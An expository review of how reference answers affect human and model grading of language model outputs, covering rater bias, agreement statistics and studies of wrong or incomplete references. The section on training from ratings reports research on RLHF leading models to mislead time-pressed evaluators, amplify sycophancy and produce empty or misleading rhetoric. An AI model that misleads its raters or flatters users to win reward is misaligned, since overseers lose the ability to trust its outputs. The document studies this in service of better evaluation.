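# Reference answers shown to human raters who grade model outputs

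## What a reference answer is and what it can change in a rating

Companies and researchers who build language models, the AI systems that write text, pay people to grade the models' outputs. These raters may be crowd workers or specialists in the subject. A rater reads a task and a model's output, then scores the output, marks it right or wrong, or picks the better of two outputs. In some projects the rater also sees a reference answer (or "reference") to the same task. The project treats this answer as correct or good because an expert wrote it or because it came with the dataset that supplied the task. Grading is called reference-based when the rater sees a reference and reference-free when the rater doesn't.

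A rater who has never heard of a chemical compound can still grade an answer about its boiling point in seconds if the correct figure is on the screen. But references take work to make, and some may be wrong. They can also introduce reference bias, where raters may score an output by its similarity to the reference rather than its quality when a task has many good answers. This is an old concern in translation, where two good versions of a sentence can share few words.

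### Forms of reference

The shortest kind of reference answer is just the final answer, such as a number, a name or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A rater can use it to check whether an output's final answer is correct, but it doesn't help them judge the reasoning. A worked solution adds the steps, so a rater can find the line where an output goes wrong. However, an output that uses another valid method may match the solution only in its final answer.

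Many tasks have no short answer, so an expert may write a full reference answer. The rater then has to decide which of its features any good answer would need. If raters are given a list of required points, they don't have to make that decision themselves. *Judge Anything* (2025), which tests how well AI models grade other models' work, uses human-annotated checklists of about 19 items per task. Raters can also score a reference alongside the output as an example of good work, sometimes without knowing which is which. The reference's score is then the score the model has to beat.

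### From ratings to training

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to rank finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters first grade or compare a large set of outputs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes new answers, most of which no person reads. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

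Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities in this process. The first is the reward the developer wants, such as whether an answer is correct. The second is the human rating, which stands in for the first and usually comes from someone short of time. The third is the reward model's score, which stands in for the human rating. The reward model therefore learns to overlook whatever the raters overlook.

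Training can amplify a small bias among raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is each answer's reward. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, the wrong answer's reward is higher by ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41. Training favours the higher reward every time the choice comes up, so a 60–40 preference among raters can become close to a fixed preference in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this formally for the tendency to agree with the user. To a first approximation, if answers that endorse the user's stated belief receive more reward on average than answers that do not, optimisation produces more endorsement.

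### Why raters approve wrong answers

Raters notice tone at once but have to work to check a fact. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the outputs, with instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, and the three authors checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. The workers found factual errors in 7.1% of cautious outputs but only 2.2% of assertive ones, while the authors' estimate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. The authors concede that their own labels are imperfect, but the gap is wide. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, so training on such scores would reward the trait that hid errors from the workers.

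The study also mixed dataset references in with the model outputs and presented all of them as chatbot responses. Hosking and colleagues report that the references got the lowest quality scores of the five sources, but their figures support this only weakly. Raters who had first gone through a list of possible errors gave the references 3.50 out of 5, the lowest score by only 0.01 points. Raters who scored quality alone gave them 3.62, which ranked third. In both groups, two of the four models, Falcon 40B and MPT 30B, outscored the references. So by 2023, it was no longer safe to treat a dataset's reference answer as the best possible answer.

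Later evidence on tone is consistent with this. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement and said whether it contained an error. Of those who read a hedged version, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 40.5% of those who read a confident version.

Lack of time and lack of an answer key also matter, and the best-known measurement of this is by Wen and colleagues. They compared outputs from small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The datasets contained the correct option for every question and a reference solution for every program,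 but the evaluators saw neither.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

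Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and in the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they were not putting in less effort.

It is now unclear how much of this RLHF itself caused. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in roughly 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage. Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one setting with the full text, a newer model and different prompts. Accuracy rose above 70% and the misleading pattern disappeared.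 When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the misleading pattern did not return. Wen and colleagues reply that they left out the passage deliberately, because real judges in a hurry cannot check long texts either.

The critics ran no new study with people, and their objection concerns how the models learned, so it does not affect the figures from before RLHF, which are the most directly relevant to reference answers. At that stage, careful, paid evaluators without an answer key approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. The wider concern also remains. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect score to more than 80%, but on one benchmark it also raised the frequency of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (the use of true statements to mislead).

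Raters who never see the correct answers may learn little from experience about which models to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. This is indirect evidence about grading, because participants were taking advice and saw the correct answer, if at all, only after they had decided.

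### Discrimination and the approval threshold

A reference that makes raters reject more wrong answers has not necessarily made them better judges. They may simply have become harder to please. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Let H be the share of correct answers that a rater approves and F the share of wrong answers that the rater approves. Then

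d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory pictures each answer as giving the rater some amount of evidence that it is correct, and the rater as approving whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines them, d′ is the distance between the two distributions of evidence, in units of their spread, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to their midpoint. Here d′ measures discrimination and c the approval threshold. A negative c means a lenient rater and a positive c a strict one.

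Suppose a rater without a reference approves 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The rater's discrimination is poor (d′ ≈ 0.59) and the threshold for approval is generous (c ≈ −0.55). With a reference, the same rater approves 75% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so d′ rises to about 1.52 and c to about 0.08. Discrimination more than doubles, but the rater also rejects 25% of correct answers, up from 20%.

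Whether that is a good trade depends on how many outputs are correct. If 50% are, the share of right verdicts rises from 60% to 77.5%. If 95% are, it falls from 78% to about 75%, because most of the extra rejections are of correct outputs. The break-even point for this rater is about 89% correct outputs, which a strong model can easily exceed on easy questions.

Costs matter too. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the best rule for a person checking statements is to flag one when the evidence is at least β* times likelier under an error than under a true statement, with

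β* = [Pr(true)/Pr(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

The top of the second fraction is the value of leaving a true statement alone plus the penalty for wrongly changing one, and the bottom is the value of catching an error plus the penalty for missing one. If nine statements in ten are true and the two sums are equal, β* is 9, and the checker should flag a statement only on strong evidence. If nine in ten are still true but the bottom sum is nine times the top, β* drops to 1.

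The two quantities can change separately. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a hypothetical organisation that tolerates false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. It then catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, but its skill, measured by d′, stays at 0.86. In a contrasting case, Park and colleagues used three different prompts to ask judge models, which are language models that grade outputs in place of people, to find missing steps in an explanation. People can also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's scores for teaching videos objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct scores. The table restates these results as approvals.

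| Who graded, and how | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rater, no reference | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Invented rater, with reference | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Judge models, generic prompt (Park and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.35 | −0.67 |
| Judge models, prompt listing the error types | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.65 | −0.02 |
| Judge models, prompt aimed at missing steps | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
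| Human experts (*EduPanel*) | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.13 | −0.72 |

Of the three prompts, the one aimed at missing steps catches the most errors, but it also rejects half of the sound explanations, so it discriminates less well than the prompt before it. A study that reported only the errors caught would wrongly rank it above that prompt.

The same caution applies to the finding on confident tone. The percentages that Park and colleagues give for each tone are too low to come from flawed explanations alone, and appear to combine flawed and sound ones. A confident tone may therefore have made readers less likely to report an error, whether or not there was one, without making them worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones.

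A rater who rejects all ten wrong answers in a batch has F = 0, and z(0) is infinite, so small samples need an adjustment. The usual one adds 0.5 to the number of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the total number of wrong answers, which gives F = 0.5/11, or about 0.05.

### Agreement between raters

Computing d′ requires knowing which answers are correct. Many projects don't know this, so they instead measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same scores. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, describes agreement as the main quality measure annotation teams use.

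Raw agreement flatters raters when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random, at their own usual rate. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of bias triggers in news, two annotators looked for appeals to popularity in 50 articles. One found them in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, or 90%, but would have agreed on 87% by chance, so kappa is only 0.23. For another category, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11, which *BAIT* attributes to a difference in threshold rather than scattered judgement. Low agreement can thus come from raters who see the same things but apply different thresholds.

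Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement between raters, and it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales such as one to five. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Neither agreement nor kappa measures accuracy, and a reference can raise both without making raters more accurate. Suppose two raters work without a reference on a batch that is half correct and half wrong, and each gives the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree on 82% of items, and kappa is 0.64. If both then faithfully follow a reference that leads to the wrong verdict on 10% of items, spread evenly over correct and wrong answers, each is still right 90% of the time, but kappa rises to 1 because they now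 make the same mistakes. A project that takes the majority verdict of three raters would lose accuracy, because the majority is right about 97% of the time when the raters make independent mistakes and 90% of the time when they all follow the same faulty reference.

Raters can also make the same errors when they see no reference. Hosking and colleagues report good agreement among crowd workers on factual errors (0.64 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure), but workers recruited the same way for a later batch missed most of the errors that the authors found. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) warns that high agreement may reflect only the rules of thumb that annotators share. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), two panels of people rated the same items, each with high internal reliability (0.79 and 0.83). A single judge model looked strongly validated against one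 panel and unrelated to the other.

Direct checks of labels that annotators agreed on are rare and small. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), an expert reviewed the labels on which two annotators had agreed, and confirmed all of them in one set but 83.3% in another. The second set began with only 15 citations, so the expert left one or two labels unconfirmed. A study of reference answers needs a larger check of this kind, using correct verdicts established independently of the reference the raters saw.

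## Factual questions: judging with and without the right answer in view

A reference answer should help raters most on factual questions with one right answer. The rater only has to compare the output with the reference, and there are few other good answers that the rater might wrongly mark down for not matching it. Measuring the benefit requires a controlled comparison in which raters grade the same outputs with and without the reference, and their grades are checked against independent verdicts.

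### Crowd workers with and without a key

Muller, Soldaini and colleagues (2021) ran part of such a comparison in *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation*. They were building systems that answer questions in full sentences, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write reference answers from Wikipedia passages. For a question about what pallid sturgeons eat, the reference gives various insects and fish, depending on the season. Five workers then checked each reference, and the researchers kept it only if at least three found it correct, complete and understandable on its own.

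Workers judged the answers of one English system under both conditions. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| At least four raters agree | 55.0% | 85.4% |
| All raters agree | 16.4% | 55.3% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The figures are consistent with five raters per answer. Five people tossing coins would all agree on about 6% of answers, and at least four would agree on 37.5%, so the workers without a reference answer did only somewhat better than chance. Those workers may still have had a passage to help them, since Muller and colleagues contrast references with the usual practice of giving raters source documents.

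The experiment measured only agreement, which can rise simply because raters see the same reference answer. If there were five raters, the figures in the table imply that the more common verdict made up about 56% of ratings without the reference and about 70% with it. Less guessing would produce that shift, because guesses pull the split towards 50–50, but raters who all followed the reference without thinking could also produce it.

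Raters without a reference answer can also agree well if they have another way to check the facts. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), two annotators judged 1,490 answers using a search engine but no reference. They disagreed on 202 of them (13.6%), for a kappa of 0.73, mostly on questions with more subjective answers. The questions and the people differed from those in the Mechanical Turk experiment, so the search engine may explain only part of the gap in agreement. Still, the result suggests that a project can get some of the benefit of a reference by having raters look things up.

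A reference may also let non-specialists grade specialist material. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the authors graded answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o with the official answer and the relevant legal documents beside them. They reached a kappa of 0.88, and the paper reports that the grading could be done without legal expertise. Nobody graded the same answers without these materials, so it is unclear how much of the agreement was due to the official answers.

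Even with an answer key, raters need a rule for what counts as a match. The two authors accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers, while the study's judge model accepted 62%. Part of the difference arose because the judge model tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but incomplete, while people tended to accept them. The guidelines for human raters in *Judging the Judges* (2024) are also strict about omissions. If the reference is "December 20", a rater must mark "December" incorrect, but "December 20, in Paris" counts as correct as long as the extra detail is not wrong. So two projects with identical references could report different accuracy for the same model.

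### Errors that the answer does not reveal

The most detailed controlled evidence on accuracy comes from judge models. A judge model can grade an answer without a reference and then again with one, with no memory of the first grading to affect the second.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that a judge can miss without the source material. A user asked for the average cost of adding a storey to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge model that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same model also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, so a reader who had not seen the passages had no reason to suspect it.

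Kumar and colleagues also ran three judge models on claims that already had correct labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Having the source made a much larger difference than the choice of model, even though the most expensive model cost at least 10 times as much as the cheapest. A source text differs from a reference answer because the judge still has to find the relevant fact in it. The team reports that a reference answer also helped on questions with a single right answer, but not on news summaries.

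Judges without a reference tend to score generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts. The models' scores changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a reference can correct this. They introduced MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions for testing chatbots, and used GPT-4 as the judge. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt. When prompted to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6. When it solved the problem separately and was then shown its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3. GPT-4 could solve many of these problems, but reading a wrong answer first misled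 it. A reference that the judge writes itself can fix that kind of failure, but it cannot supply knowledge the judge lacks.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied both parts of the problem with newer tests in three languages. They measured each judge model's knowledge of the task it was to grade, then varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. Without a reference, the models marked too many wrong answers as correct. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller. The changes generally brought the models closer to human verdicts on a subset of answers that people had also graded.

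### Questions that the judge cannot answer

If a reference works by supplying missing knowledge, it should help most on questions the judge would get wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. They asked financial professionals to write 160 questions, each with a full reference answer, in 80 two-part conversations. Writing, cleaning and checking each question and its answer took about an hour.

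In one of them, a business leases telephones for two years from April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the question is how the lease affects its accounts for 2023. The reference spreads the total of $21,000 evenly, which gives $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that, or $7,875, to 2023. The business has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, so it must also record $4,875 as owed. An answer that charged only the $3,000 payment to 2023 could look sensible to a rater who didn't know the accounting rule.

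The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which came with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found that 15 of these answers were either wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, and rewrote them by hand.

Six language models then answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three annotators marked each answer while looking at the reference answer. They could consult any resource except a chatbot, and had to reject an answer if any part of it was wrong. All three gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed only that they were unsure.

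Five of the six models also served as judges. Each graded answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert reference. The annotators had also marked the judges' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues were able to separate the questions each judge could answer from those it could not. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators when the judge graded one answer at a time.

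| Judge model | Could answer: none | Own | Expert | Could not answer: none | Own | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

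Without a reference, all five judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer, and using their own answers as references helped little or not at all. A judge that misunderstands the lease rule will repeat the error in its reference and then approve outputs that share it. The expert reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81 on these questions. It also helped on questions the judges could answer, but less.

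The two halves of the table are hard to compare. With an expert reference, GPT-4o has a higher kappa on the questions it could not answer than on those it could, probably because kappa depends on how evenly the verdicts divide between correct and incorrect. Comparing reference types within one half is safer.

A small model with reference answers could match or beat a larger one without them. Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references scored 0.54 and 0.56 on the two groups of questions, while GPT-4o without references scored 0.46 and 0.16. The references reduced both the share of wrong answers that the judges approved and the share of correct answers that they rejected, so the judges became better at telling the two apart (higher d′), not just stricter.

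The main weakness of the design is that the annotators had seen the same expert references as the judges. A further test partly addresses this by replacing the expert references with GPT-4o's answers, for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Average kappa across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the expert references. So about two-thirds of the gain remained when the judges saw a different text from the annotators. The rest could come from better explanations in the expert references or from judges and annotators seeing the same wording, but the margins of error of 0.06 to 0.08 make the exact split uncertain.

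The models in this study date from 2024 and earlier, and GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Stronger judges can answer more of these questions and would probably gain less from references on them. They would then need references for harder questions, and those references take experts longer to write.

### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges expert references that people had edited to contain a mistake and a wrong final answer while keeping the original style. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa fell to 0.21, less than half the figure with no reference. References taken at random from other questions did not cause a similar drop overall, with a kappa of 0.50. A plausible lease calculation with one bad step is harder for a judge to dismiss than an answer about leases attached to a question about bonds.

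The wrong references mostly caused judges to reject correct answers, but in a few cases a judge noticed the mistake, ignored the reference and graded the answer correctly.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied that second kind of behaviour and found much more of it. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a false one, chosen either at random or to be plausible. For a question whose answer was the Italian goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the random replacement was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, and kept only swaps that contradicted what the judge models had learned in training.

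Thirteen judge models had to grade each candidate answer against the reference they were given, even if it was false. With "Jens Lehmann" as the reference, a judge was supposed to approve the Lehmann answer and reject the Buffon one. A judge that relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference would do the opposite and score 0%, while a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which the swaps lowered accuracy especially sharply.

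| Judge model | Random swap: original → swapped | Plausible swap: original → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The worst failures came when the candidate matched the swapped reference and the judge rejected it anyway. Judges did this more often when the swap brought in a famous person than when it brought in an obscure one. More detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

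Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the weakness. Their results support this for model size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 lost far less than the standard one. Recent judge models may therefore follow a short reference much more faithfully than 2024 models did.

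Whether that is an improvement depends on why the model and the reference disagree. If a record has a new holder since the model was trained, the judge should follow the reference. If the dataset contains a mistake, a judge that follows the reference will carry the mistake into the scores.

In another condition of the experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own mistaken answer to the question, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judge readily followed a false reference that matched its own answer. This result is relevant to references that models write for themselves, because disagreement between a judge and a reference can expose an error in one of them, but not an error they share.

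Together, the two studies suggest that judges resist a false reference when it contradicts something they know well, but accept a plausible one when they know little about the subject, which is also when they most need a reference.

### From judge models to people

A human rater who doesn't know how to account for a lease has no more basis for judging an answer about one than a model that doesn't know, so references should help people most on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. The success of small models with an answer key also suggests that a non-specialist with a good reference might replace a specialist without one, as long as comparing the output with the reference takes no special skill. The legal grading in *Beyond Case Law* is consistent with this.

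The size of the effect may be quite different for human raters and judge models. A crowd worker grading trivia has far fewer facts to draw on than a large language model, so the worker stands to gain more from a correct reference but is also less able to reject a false one. A judge model may reject Joyce John II because it has stored the fact that Buffon kept goal for Italy, while a person who doesn't follow football might accept the name.

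People can also search for a suspicious claim, ask a colleague or mark an item as doubtful, which most of the judge models in these experiments could not do. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* include "maybe correct" and "maybe incorrect" for doubtful items. But people get tired, and a rater paid by the item has little reason to question a key that the employer supplied. Muller and colleagues did not plant any wrong references, so their experiment cannot show how often crowd workers would catch one. Research on people who see a model's suggestions offers some guidance, but a suggestion carries less authority than an official answer.

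### How many wrong references a project can tolerate

Wrong references can be common in large datasets. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied MS MARCO, a collection of questions with human-written answers and up to 10 paragraphs of supporting text. Crowd workers checked the reference answers in the same way as the outputs of four AI systems. They decided whether each answer was plausible, then whether each paragraph supported it, and highlighted the passage that justified their decision.

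The workers judged only 73.5% of the references correct according to at least one paragraph, about 2 percentage points more than for the best system's answers. The researchers inspected 30 of the rejected references and found that about 95% were incorrect. One incorrect reference gave 37 to 41 weeks as the stage of pregnancy when a mother can feel the fetus move, which is roughly when babies are born. Two systems gave the same answer and received a perfect score on ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of word overlap with the reference. A rater who trusted the reference would also have approved their answer.

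If 95% of the rejections were justified, about 25% of the references were wrong. This estimate rests on a sample of 30 and leaves out wrong references that the workers accepted. Correctness was also judged only against the supplied paragraphs. But many of these mistakes were avoidable, because 62% of the questions with rejected references could be answered from the paragraphs.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when such errors outweigh the benefit. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time without a reference, 95% of the time with a correct one and 20% of the time with a wrong one. If a share e of the references is wrong, their accuracy is

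0.95(1 − e) + 0.20e = 0.95 − 0.75e

Accuracy falls below the unaided 75% once e exceeds about 0.27. With 25% of references wrong, as in MS MARCO, accuracy would be about 76%, so the references would barely help. With 37.5% wrong, the share of faulty GPT-4 references in MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, it would be about 67%. The actual harm would be smaller, because some of those faulty references had the right final answer.

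The break-even point also depends on how often the model is correct. When the reference is wrong, a rater who always follows it rejects every correct output, but also most wrong ones, since they seldom contain the same mistake as the reference. If 80% of outputs are correct, this rater gives the right verdict on about 20% of all outputs, as in the example. If only 40% are correct, the rater is right on about 60%, and the break-even point rises to about 0.57. If 95% are correct, the rater is right on about 5%, and the break-even point falls to 0.22. A set of references that was good enough for a weak model can therefore become harmful as models improve.

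Better raters also have less to gain from references. If people with a search engine are right 90% of the time without a reference, and the other numbers in the original example stay the same, references lower their accuracy when more than about 7% of the references are wrong.

If checking the references cut the share of wrong ones from 25% to 5% in the original example, accuracy would rise from 76% to 91%. Krumdick and colleagues recommend that projects verify every reference, and their results suggest that a model can write the first draft if an expert confirms it. Projects can also mix the references in with the model outputs and have raters judge them without a key, as Chaganty and colleagues did. At the $0.40 per answer they paid, checking 1,000 references once would cost $400.

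## Correct answers that the reference does not contain

Raters can mark good outputs wrong even when every reference answer is correct, because the reference may give only one of several right answers. One widely used dataset includes a question about what Beijing used to be called and gives "Peking" as the answer. It does not list "Jicheng", an older name that is also right. A rater who has only the reference must decide whether "Jicheng" is a mistake.

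### What exact matching misses

Many projects have avoided that decision by having a program compare the text. Exact matching counts an output as correct only if it is identical to a listed answer, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Token F1 is more lenient and gives partial credit for shared words. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) shows that both can fail badly. On the question of whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, "Napoleon" scores zero on both measures against the reference "Napoleon's". On a question about computational complexity, the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP".

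Kamalloo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many correct answers exact matching missed. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Annotators judged the answers using a search engine but no reference, and did not know which answers came from the dataset. When the team added every answer the annotators accepted to the reference answers, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points on average.

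| System | Accuracy, exact match | Accuracy, human judgment | Share of right answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model, tended to write long statements when it had no examples to imitate, so exact matching penalised its style. EMDR² ranked first of the 12 under exact matching, but InstructGPT with examples ranked first under human judgment.

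These systems are obsolete, but reference lists still miss right answers for the same reasons. Of the 493 right answers that matched nothing on the list, about half meant the same as a listed answer, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, 15% were more or less precise than the reference, and about 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. A rater can see at once that the two versions of Ambedkar's name match, but the reference doesn't help a rater judge "the Postal Service" when the question asks for an example of a US government monopoly and the list leaves it out.

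As with wrong references, the damage grows as models improve. Suppose 10% of a model's right answers are missing from the references, and a rater rejects every answer that doesn't match them. If the model is right 70% of the time, the rater rejects 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones in every 100. If it is right 98% of the time, the rater rejects 2 wrong answers and about 10 right ones.

*Let the Agent Search* (2026) examined 406 answers to simple questions about dated facts that the official scoring had rejected, and judged 371 (91.4%) correct. The dataset had kept only one of several right answers. The researchers were checking their own system and had a reason to be lenient, but the missing answers were in the same database of facts that had supplied the questions.

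### Judging an answer against a reference

Bulian and colleagues asked people to make the comparison instead, using SQuAD, a reading test that pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage. Raters saw the question, the passage, a reference and a candidate answer that matched no reference exactly. They first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it wasn't, they said whether it gave the person asking at least the same information as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Raters who said no then indicated whether the candidate removed important information, added too much, or both.

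A candidate was equivalent to the reference only if it passed the first two questions. This definition is deliberately one-sided, so a candidate that improves on the reference gets full credit. For example, one question asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, and the reference was "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted an answer that added the use of immunosuppressive medication.

Raters accepted 55% of the pairs overall. Where several people rated the same pair, they all agreed 88% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. Raters accepted 40% of the unmatched answers from BiDAF, an older system, and 67% of those from Luke, a newer one. Counting the accepted answers as correct raised Luke's accuracy from 89.8% to 96.8%, which removed about two-thirds of its apparent errors.

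The passage probably increased agreement, since it limits how many right answers a question can have. The questionnaire covers only whether a candidate can replace the reference, and some right answers cannot. One question in another dataset asks for a city in the American Midwest, and the reference is Des Moines. A rater following these steps would have to mark "Kansas City" as a completely different answer, which would end the questionnaire.

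### Questions with several readings

The Kansas City answer comes from EfficientQA, a 2020 contest for size-limited question-answering systems. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) describe how three raters judged each answer from eight systems without comparing it with a reference. The raters worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. They then labelled the answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (right under some reading of the question) or "definitely incorrect".

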